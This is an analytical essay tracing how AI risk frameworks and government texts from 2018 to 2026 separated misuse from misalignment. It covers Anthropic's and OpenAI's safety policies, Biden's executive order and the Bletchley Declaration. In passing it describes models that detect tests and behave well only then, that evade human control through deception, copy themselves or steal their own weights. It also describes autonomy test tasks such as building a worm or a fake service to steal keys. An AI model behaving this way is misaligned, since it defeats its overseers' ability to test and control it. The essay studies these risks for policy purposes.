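The same dangerous capability can lead to harm through misuse or misalignment. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could help a criminal break into a bank's computers or, if its own goals were faulty, break out of its developer's. A hacking test therefore helps assess both risks. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities. Some, such as helping to build weapons, would mostly interest a malicious user, while others, such as recognising when a test is under way, would mostly help a misaligned model evade its overseers.

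"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming the model is misused or misaligned. A developer can apply this rule without deciding whether misuse or misalignment is more likely. To release such a model, the developer would need both strong controls against misuse and strong evidence that the model behaves as intended.

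The distinction between capability and propensity does not match the one between misuse and misalignment. One of the suggested alignment evaluations checks whether a model resists malicious users who seek its dangerous capabilities. Refusing such users therefore counts as good alignment, as it did in Anthropic's 2021 definition of an aligned assistant.

Shevlane and colleagues left out structural risks, because testing one model reveals little about harm that depends on the surrounding society. They also admitted that tests can miss things. GPT-3, for example, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better at some tasks. A model that can detect a test might behave well only during the test, which is a small-scale version of Bostrom's treacherous turn. And if developers train models to pass the tests, passing is no longer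 good evidence of safety, a problem the group compared to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

### Anthropic's safety levels

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) turned this kind of testing into a company rule, which it called a Responsible Scaling Policy. It credited the idea to Christiano and to his nonprofit's testing team, ARC Evals, which later became the independent organisation METR. The policy covered catastrophes that an AI model causes directly, either through misuse or through "autonomy and replication", in which a model spreads and acts against the intentions of its designers or users.

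Anthropic based the structure of its framework on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous organisms, and called its version AI Safety Levels (ASL).

| Level | Dangerous capabilities | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly none, as in a program that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs, such as information about weapons that is too unreliable to be useful | A usage policy, refusal training, and security against opportunistic thieves |
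| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomy | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat, and release only after experts fail to get dangerous help from the model |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Anthropic had to define this level before training an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. Either trigger was enough to move a model up to ASL-3.

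The misuse trigger depends on uplift, which Anthropic judged against what an attacker could already do using search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from this baseline, so rivals' releases could not raise it, whereas each version of GPT-2 had raised the baseline for the next. Better defences could still lower a model's level.

For the autonomy trigger, a model had to pass at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert between two and eight hours. One success in ten attempts counted as a pass, because Anthropic expected that it could easily raise such a success rate. The five placeholder tasks Anthropic gave were meant to test whether a model could survive on its own, but they largely tested hacking, fraud and sabotage. In one, the model has to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. In another,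 it has to write a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and spread it across a small test network. Only one task, adding a feature to a piece of web software, involves nothing that a criminal would want.

To decide whether a model was ASL-3, Anthropic counted whatever it could do after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training, because a thief could remove the model's refusals for less than that. Refusal training therefore could not keep a model out of ASL-3, and Anthropic's main requirement before training an ASL-3 model was better security. Refusals and filters mattered later, when Anthropic decided whether to release the model.

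Anthropic also promised to test its models during training, after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in method. It tried to set the warning level low enough that a model reaching it would need a further sixfold increase to become dangerous. A model that fell just short of the warning level in one test would therefore pass it by the next, after a fourfold increase, and would still need a further 1.5-fold increase to become dangerous. This margin depended on how accurately Anthropic had estimated where the danger began.

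If a model set off the warning before the security measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy had an exception for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in consultation with governments.

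### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023. OpenAI used a separate scale for each of four kinds of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each scale had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model develops valuable attacks on well-protected targets without human help | It does so across all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
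| CBRN | Someone with basic training can create a threat with the model's help | Anyone can, or an expert can create a highly dangerous new threat |
| Persuasion | The model's content is as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a country | It can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests |
| Model autonomy | The model does open-ended research tasks that are a significant step towards improving itself | It can survive and copy itself in the outside world, steal its own parameters, or do AI research unaided |

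(Some levels have alternative conditions that the table leaves out.)

OpenAI would score each model twice. The "pre-mitigation" score would come from testing a version without safeguards, fine-tuned where necessary to be as good as possible at the harmful task. The "post-mitigation" score would come from the same tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if every post-mitigation score was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if every one was High or lower. A pre-mitigation score of High in any category also required tighter security against theft.

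OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and its sample scorecard had an X in place of most numbers. A new Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence and make recommendations. The chief executive would normally decide, and the board could overrule him. OpenAI also said that independent auditors would check its results, but its worked examples made this conditional on finding qualified auditors.

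### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a company runs its scheduled tests halfway through training a model. With the model's help, people who have taken one university biology course can work out how to make a known biological weapon, which they can't do with search engines and textbooks alone. The model makes skilled hackers more than twice as fast but can't break into well-protected systems by itself. It passes one of the five autonomy tasks.

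Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the biology result alone is enough to classify this model as ASL-3, despite its poor autonomy result. If the company has already built the stronger security, it puts that security in place and continues training. If not, it pauses training and checks whether the test was too cautious. If the test was sound, training resumes only once the security is in place and the company has defined the next level.

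Once training is over, the company adds refusal training and filters. World-class experts then spend dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from the protected model. The company can release the model only if they fail, and it must then watch for attempts at catastrophic misuse and make sure that records of conversations are kept for at least 30 days.

Under OpenAI's framework, the same model has pre-mitigation scores of High for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity. The company must already have tightened security, but it may keep developing the model because the limit on development applies only above High. It then adds safeguards and repeats the tests. If the CBRN score drops to Medium, the company can release the model. If not, the company might still offer it to a restricted group of trusted users, a restriction OpenAI regarded as a possible safeguard.

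The two companies' commitments differ most when security is late. Anthropic promised to stop training in that case. OpenAI promised that security would be ready in time, but specified a halt to development only for models that were becoming Critical.

In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, its staff discover a better prompting technique and now expect a model to reach Critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI cannot continue training until it has safeguards that would hold the risk at High. For any Critical model, it also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin tasks at that level of risk "unless explicitly instructed to do so".

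### What the frameworks joined

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. It called its thresholds critical capability levels and set them in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. It planned to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute. As at Anthropic, some safeguards protected the model from theft and others controlled its release. DeepMind listed the two kinds on separate scales.

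Within eight months, three of the leading laboratories had adopted much the same design, a single procedure for misuse and loss of control in which test results trigger safeguards. They also used security against both risks, since strong security stops a spy from taking a model's parameters and may also stop the model from sending them out itself. Under its rules for monitoring its own staff, Anthropic would look for both harmful use by employees and unexpected actions by the AI.

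The safeguards at release were less unified. Blocking questions about pathogens or limiting a model to trusted users protects the public from malicious customers, but does little about a model that sabotages an honest customer's work. Evidence of good alignment, in turn, can leave misuse unaddressed. OpenAI's condition included the phrase "unless explicitly instructed", so a model that never starts an attack on its own but always carries one out on request would satisfy it. OpenAI would need its controls on users to prevent such requested attacks. Bostrom had described this problem of the obedient oracle in 2014.

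Even the autonomy categories were partly about misuse. OpenAI explained its autonomy category first by saying that autonomous models would let people run large-scale misuse that adapts when somebody tries to shut it down. It then mentioned models that escape or improve themselves.

### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta of its *Preparedness Framework* with a second version, which tracks three areas instead of four: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would deal with in other ways, such as by banning political campaigning in its usage rules and investigating misuse. This was a large change for a company that had held back GPT-2 mainly because of fake news and impersonation. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

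OpenAI also moved several concerns about autonomy, including models that copy themselves or undermine safeguards, to a list of subjects for further research. It dropped the Low and Medium levels and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a further revision was under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident affecting the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking as reasons for stronger safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI, still using the Preparedness Framework to judge the model, confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

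### Revisions at Anthropic

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published that October, replaced the general autonomy trigger with one for AI that can do AI research. A model's ability to act alone became a prompt for further testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the security standard so that those protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The change clearly showed that a company that writes its own rules can loosen them shortly before they apply.

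The biggest change to Anthropic's policy came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the stricter industry standard alone.

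Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, gives the company's reason: if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Its argument has some force, but every company in a race can make it. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, whereas the new one excuses it from the industry standard under ordinary competition.

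The thresholds are also more specific than those of 2023:

| Threshold | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | AI that significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use them |
| New chemical or biological weapons | AI that can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI with wide access to sensitive systems and enough skill at deception that it could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage |
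| Automated research | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress |

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If AI normally improves by a factor of nine in a year, measured in effective compute, it would have to improve by a factor of about 81.

Anthropic's industry recommendations for this last threshold include restrictions on a company's own staff, "up to and including the company’s CEO". Bostrom had treated a technician secretly redirecting a superintelligence as an ordinary management problem, but by 2026 Anthropic thought developers should have to show they could prevent it.

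In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Five days later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, according to a filing for its share offering quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen in existing ones.

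Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause alone, but was now holding back models voluntarily. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still described pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and called for legislation that would slow the whole field. Several governments had already begun to require frameworks by law.

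### Did misuse crowd out misalignment?

The original frameworks can be criticized for giving misuse the attention that misalignment needed. Anthropic described its release tests for ASL-3 models in detail, and almost all of them were about misuse. The same tests applied to a model that reached ASL-3 only because it could act autonomously. Anthropic did not expect to need a positive case that its models would not undermine its safeguards until ASL-4, which it covered in a section labelled "early thoughts". OpenAI asked for evidence of alignment only at Critical. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document but thought that its Critical thresholds and its High threshold for autonomy were too high. If he was right, OpenAI would start to worry about a model's own aims too late.

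One reply is that limits on capability protect against both dangers and were the ones companies knew how to test in 2023. A biologist can judge whether a chatbot's instructions would work, but nobody had a comparable test for whether a model would still behave as intended once it had a real chance to escape. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build, so a rule that depended on them might have been impossible to enforce.

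The companies could also reply that they were working on alignment elsewhere. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. But a research team cannot block a release the way a failed test can, and OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, complained as he left that safety had taken second place to products, but he didn't blame work on misuse.

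Later practice weakens the complaint further. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment before any other threat and devotes more than 60 pages to it. When Astra approached a hacking threshold, OpenAI responded with more monitoring of its models' reasoning and more alignment research, as well as better security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers protection against misuse and misalignment together when a model goes on sale.

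The texts support a narrower version of the complaint. In 2023 the companies wrote detailed conditions for misuse and postponed most of those for misalignment, although misalignment was the older concern. There is little evidence that work on misuse caused the delay. The misuse work also gave the companies testing teams, security plans and a habit of checking models before release, all of which they later used to address misalignment.

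### Safety outside the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, challenged the assumption that a developer can make a model safe by testing and training it. They argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a shop from a fraudster, so complying may help a fraudster, but refusing would also turn away legitimate shops.

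Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, where an attack reaches its target. An email provider can see that the same message has gone to thousands of strangers, and a browser can warn people about the fake bank website it links to. These defences work whether a person or any model wrote the message. They still thought testing models was useful, but mainly as an early warning to the people who run such defences.

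The argument is convincing for phishing, and Anderljung and Hazell had been pessimistic about phishing filters for the same reason. It also makes OpenAI's scorecard look odd, because if restricting a model to trusted users can lower its post-mitigation score, the score describes a particular release rather than the model.

But the frameworks always relied partly on measures outside the model, such as monitoring accounts, limiting who gets access, and protecting against theft. In 2023 Anthropic already allowed for a model's level to fall if society's defences improved. By 2026 it also planned to identify the most worrying routes to new biological weapons and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them, which is close to the early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted. The 2026 misalignment threshold depends partly on where people use a system and how much they rely on it.

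The case for putting safeguards on the model is stronger where downstream defences are weak or an attack would be very hard to reverse. Email providers can block a bad message within minutes and learn from each one they miss. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, but if they miss a dangerous one, the next line of defence may be a hospital. A safeguard on one company's model fails if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a weakness that downstream defences do not share. A company's threshold for biological weapons is therefore a reason to improve those defences as well.

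## The government texts of 2023

While the companies were writing their frameworks, governments were deciding which AI risks to act on. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary promises from AI companies. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and two days later governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed to a joint declaration. All three texts deal with misuse and, at least briefly, with loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI.

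| | White House commitments (July) | Executive Order 14110 (October) | Bletchley Declaration (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | Seven companies, then eight more | President Biden, using existing powers | 28 countries, including China, and the EU |
| Force | Voluntary | Binding on federal agencies, with reporting duties for some companies | No legal duties |
| Misuse | Help with weapons and hacking | Help with weapons and hacking | "Intentional misuse", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology |
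| Loss of control | Models that copy themselves | Models that evade human control, or copy themselves | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Other harms | Bias, loss of privacy, unlabelled AI images and sound | Discrimination, fraud, harm to workers, loss of privacy | Disinformation, bias, loss of privacy |

### The companies' promises

The first seven companies to make the voluntary commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The White House (2023) announced the other eight in September.

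The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies, including watermarks for AI-generated images and better protection of unreleased models against thieves and disloyal staff. The companies also promised red teaming, with significant attention to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; models that copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias. Self-replication is the only subject that clearly comes from worries about loss of control, and it is listed without explanation.

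The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already released. The companies therefore made no new promise to test the products they were already selling.

### The "dual-use foundation model"

The order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as the Federal Register published it, is much longer and more precise. Its demands on AI developers depend largely on one new term, the "dual-use foundation model". This is a model trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, that has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of how a model might do this:

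- It substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.
- It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The weapons example describes a model that helps beginners. A model that helped only trained virologists would not fit it, though the words "such as" allow for dangers not listed. A model that could help build a weapon met the definition whatever safeguards its developer had added, including training it to refuse. Refusals also made no difference under Anthropic's policy or to OpenAI's "pre-mitigation" score.

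Nobody can measure these abilities in a model that does not exist yet, so the order used computing power as a temporary substitute. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the biological one in about 17 minutes. (Real clusters take longer because they never run at their theoretical maximum.)

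These thresholds were easy to apply, but they were a poor measure of danger. A model above a threshold had to be reported even if it was harmless, while the drug-discovery software that generated designs for nerve agents in 2022 would have been far below it.

Developers of reportable models had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, who held the model's parameters, how the parameters were protected, and what red teaming had found. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any results on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. These subjects closely match the first four on the July list, in the same sequence, but leave out bias. The order did not require a company to pass a test or get permission before releasing a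 model.

Biden's executive order called for far more work on misuse than on loss of control. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help people make weapons, and commissioned a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. He also wanted suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen purchases, and federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that did. American cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained models that might be useful for cyberattacks. The order's safety and security section gave no agency a comparable task on models that evade human control.

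### How "dual use" came to cover the control problem

In export control, "dual use" describes goods with both civilian and military applications, such as lasers and aircraft electronics. Biosecurity specialists use the term for research that could help cure a disease or spread one. The 2018 report had applied it to AI. In all these cases the technology works as its user intends, and the danger is that someone will use it to do harm.

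A model that deceives its overseers does not fit this pattern, since it could be dangerous even if everyone using it meant well. It does fit the order's definition, which depends on whether a model is good at something dangerous and does not require anyone to intend harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had used the same reasoning five months earlier.

The third example is ambiguous because "permitting the evasion" does not specify who evades. The more natural reading is that the model escapes control, and the order's separate concern with self-replication supports this, but the phrase could also describe a criminal using a model to hide from the police. The order does not explain why its drafters chose "dual-use". The term may have appealed to them because the reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a law about national defence, and "dual-use" was already a national security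 term.

### Misuse and control at Bletchley

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the summit, the British government said the meeting would concentrate on misuse, such as the use of AI in biological attacks or cyberattacks, and on loss of control. It also defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which "could be deliberate or accidental". This definition was broader than the common usage of 2016, which covered only accidents.

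*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of both risks in one sentence, calling them "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The governments said they were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that serious harm could be deliberate or unintentional. They agreed to study the risks, develop their own policies and meet again, but did not commit to any particular law or limit.

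The summit's discussions treated misuse and loss of control differently. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the British summary of the first day, records that participants in the session on misuse thought GPT-4 and similar models already made attacks slightly easier for less sophisticated people. The controlled studies of biology published the following January found no statistically significant effect. Participants in the session on loss of control concluded that current models were relatively easy to control and posed no existential risk, but that nobody could rule out such a risk from future models. They also raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development.

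The meaning of "misuse" had also narrowed. The 2018 definition covered governments that spy on dissidents, but the British introduction referred to combating misuse "by non-state actors". A definition that included government surveillance would have been awkward to use at a meeting of governments.

### Who advised the drafters

The drafting of the executive order attracted the most scrutiny. On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND, who had previously worked on technology policy at the White House, gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations, several times more than any existing model had used, along with reports on large computing clusters and screening of synthetic DNA. All three appeared in the order six weeks later.

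Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to demand an explanation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also exaggerated in claiming that the order captured all six of Alstott's proposals. Alstott wanted independent assessors to review models before and during training, and thought unsafe ones could be held back, but the order required only reports. He also wanted DNA screening to be compulsory, whereas the order encouraged it and made it a condition of research funding.

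Cruz suspected that wealthy AI interests had influenced the text. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy that October for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy had used the distinction between misuse and accident to plan its grants since 2016. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that it had also provided almost all the funding for the Georgetown research centre from which Matheny, then at the White House, recruited Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The funding helps explain how these ideas reached the government, but it does not show that a donor chose the order's wording.

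In Britain, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black represented the prime minister in talks with other countries and AI companies before the summit. The government published a discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), after eight experts had commented on it. They included Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training from human feedback; Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2; and Arvind Narayanan, who later argued that safety is not a property of a model. The paper states that it does not represent the experts' views.

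### Objections about present harms

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and Amnesty International, sent the prime minister an open letter about the summit. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes their complaint that the summit was a "closed door event" preoccupied with speculation about remote existential risks. The signatories wrote that people were already losing jobs because of algorithms, or facing unfair loan decisions and intrusive surveillance.

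The government had accepted in its introduction to the summit that bias, misinformation and job losses mattered, but thought other international bodies and national regulators were better placed to deal with them. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies act, but it does not answer the complaint that the companies building frontier models had seats at the summit while most of the people affected by AI did not.

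The charge is less convincing against the executive order, which has long passages on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The companies' July commitments had a different weakness, which was that they exempted GPT-4. This exemption supports a criticism made by Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that he called "frontier model" a "moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation.

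### Objections from defenders of open models

Others feared that governments would use misuse as a reason to restrict open models. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* eventually had more than 1,800 signatories, including Yann LeCun of Meta; France's digital minister; and Aaron Gokaslan, who had published a copy of GPT-2 in 2019. They conceded that malicious people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. They argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

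Participants in the summit session on unpredictable advances acknowledged that open models help research and transparency, but objected that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after publishing it. Both points can be true, so whether to release a model openly depends on its marginal risk.

Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about the risks and benefits of open weights, but did not restrict them. He noted that users could remove a model's safeguards. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged "great caution" about regulating open models. In July 2024 the department found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that point and recommended monitoring the risks.

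### What survived

President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office (Fortune, 2025). The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced around the time of the summit, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept testing models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*.

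After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Trump signed his own order in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order created a category called the "covered frontier model", based on hacking ability, and asked companies to give the government 30 days to examine such models before wider release. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The test leaves out weapons and the evasion of human control, which Biden's definition had included alongside hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the government had completed the voluntary scheme. The government had still not published the details by mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the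 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, so outsiders could not tell which models the scheme covered.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In Haydn Belfield's terminology, "AI security" meant protection against malicious use. But the institute continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research.

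The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both misuse and loss of control. It calls for developers of the most powerful models to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but following it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risks. That threshold is one-tenth of the one in Biden's executive order.

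In the United States, the ideas in the 2023 definition remain mainly in state law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both use the threshold of 10^26 operations and define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

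Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the routes to catastrophe in New York's law. They include expert-level help with weapons and a model that evades the control of its developer or user, both close to Biden's examples. The cyberattack route differs from Biden's because it covers attacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight". An attack in which a gang directs the model through each step might fall outside it, whereas Biden's definition would have covered a model capable of helping that gang.

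## Why misuse was given a category of its own

The table compares the seven cases as they stood at the time, leaving out what people learned later.

| Case | Feared harm | Assumed attacker | Safeguard | Evidence at the time | Terms used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use report, 2018 | Phishing, drone attacks, propaganda, surveillance | Criminals, terrorists, governments | Red teaming, more caution about publishing | Research demonstrations | Malicious use, dual use |
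| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Propagandists, extremists, spammers | Staged release | Reader surveys, forum monitoring | Malicious use, misuse |
| GPT-3 service, 2020–2022 | Spam, harassment, disinformation | Customers and their users | Usage policy, monitoring, refusal training | Cases that OpenAI caught | Misuse, harmful use |
| Biology, 2022–2023 | Pandemics, chemical attacks | Mainly people without training | Tests before release, DNA screening | Expert judgement, a class exercise | Dual use, misuse |
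| Cyberattack, 2021–2023 | Malware, break-ins | Criminals | Monitoring, limits on use | A hazard analysis, specialists' tests | Hazard, security |
| Company frameworks, 2023 | Weapons, hacking, models acting alone | Novices, experts, thieves, the model itself | Capability thresholds | Early tests | Catastrophic misuse, autonomy |
| Government texts, 2023 | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | Mainly non-state groups, the model itself | Reporting duties, red teaming | Expert opinion, companies' tests | Dual use, intentional misuse |

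In every case people worried about what someone could do with a capable model, and in most cases somebody proposed restricting access to it. They acted on thin evidence, often only demonstrations and expert judgement.

The feared harms became rarer and larger, moving from spam to pandemics. Governments mostly stopped appearing as attackers once they were writing the texts themselves. The 2018 group treated malicious use as related to AI safety but separate from it, while the companies and governments of 2023 counted misuse as part of safety but kept its separate name. An explanation has to cover both how misuse got its own name and how it later became so prominent, and most of the likely explanations cover only one.

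### The authors' own account

A month after the 2018 report came out, Shahar Avin, who led it with Miles Brundage, explained why it treated misuse separately in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Navigating AI Safety* (2018). He said the group thought accidents were very important too, but good technical reports on accidents already existed, and "we felt like a similar thing was missing for misuse".

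He also said the project began when he and Brundage noticed that people in different fields were studying malicious uses of AI separately. The two were talking to the Electronic Frontier Foundation about a DARPA contest in automated hacking, and Brundage knew people who worked on autonomous weapons. Nobody was looking at the technology across all these areas. Specialists knew the scenarios in their own field, and AI researchers had few ways to reach people in computer security or political science.

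This is the best-documented motive in the seven cases. It explains why the group wrote a report, but not why misuse was a separate subject. Avin could see a gap in the work on misuse because he already distinguished misuse from accidents, as Open Philanthropy had in 2015.

### Obedient machines

Misuse may have been given its own category because solving the control problem would not prevent it. Bostrom judged control by whether a system serves the people who run it, so a system can pass his test and still help them commit a crime. If this was the reason, one would expect the people who separated misuse to have said that solving the control problem would either leave misuse as it was or make it worse. One would also expect models to become more useful to criminals as they get better at following instructions.

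In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) develop the argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence. They call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned system might seize power, because power helps with almost any goal, while an aligned one might help a few people seize power. Those people would need the system to be fairly well aligned, because they could not use it to set up a dictatorship if it ignored their orders.

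Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that there is a trade-off, rather than a dilemma, between aligning AI systems and preventing their misuse, and that its severity depends on the alignment methods used. They think many current methods plausibly increase misuse, but that some methods need not.

OpenAI's InstructGPT fits the prediction about models. It followed instructions better than GPT-3 and produced more toxic text when asked to. The 2018 group came close to making the argument when it briefly warned about systems to which anyone could "just add your own goals", but the report's chapters on phishing and drones do not depend on that point.

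Refusal training is the main evidence that misuse and alignment can't be cleanly separated on logical grounds, because it used a method from alignment research to make models less likely to help malicious users. The drug-discovery software of 2022 poses a different problem for this explanation, since people could see the danger without a theory about obedient machines.

A more practical version of the argument is that misuse and misalignment need different safeguards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give this as Google DeepMind's reason for separating them. They sort risks by who has bad intentions, which is the user in misuse, the AI in misalignment, and no one in a third group, mistakes. For example, an AI running a power grid might mistakenly overload a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary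 engineering tests to prevent most mistakes that could do severe harm.

The 2016 category of "accidents" included both misalignment and mistakes. Sorting risks by whether an adversary is involved puts misalignment closer to misuse than to mistakes. Accordingly, in the DeepMind plan, Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and restricted access against both malicious users and misaligned models. For the models, they borrow an idea from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider.

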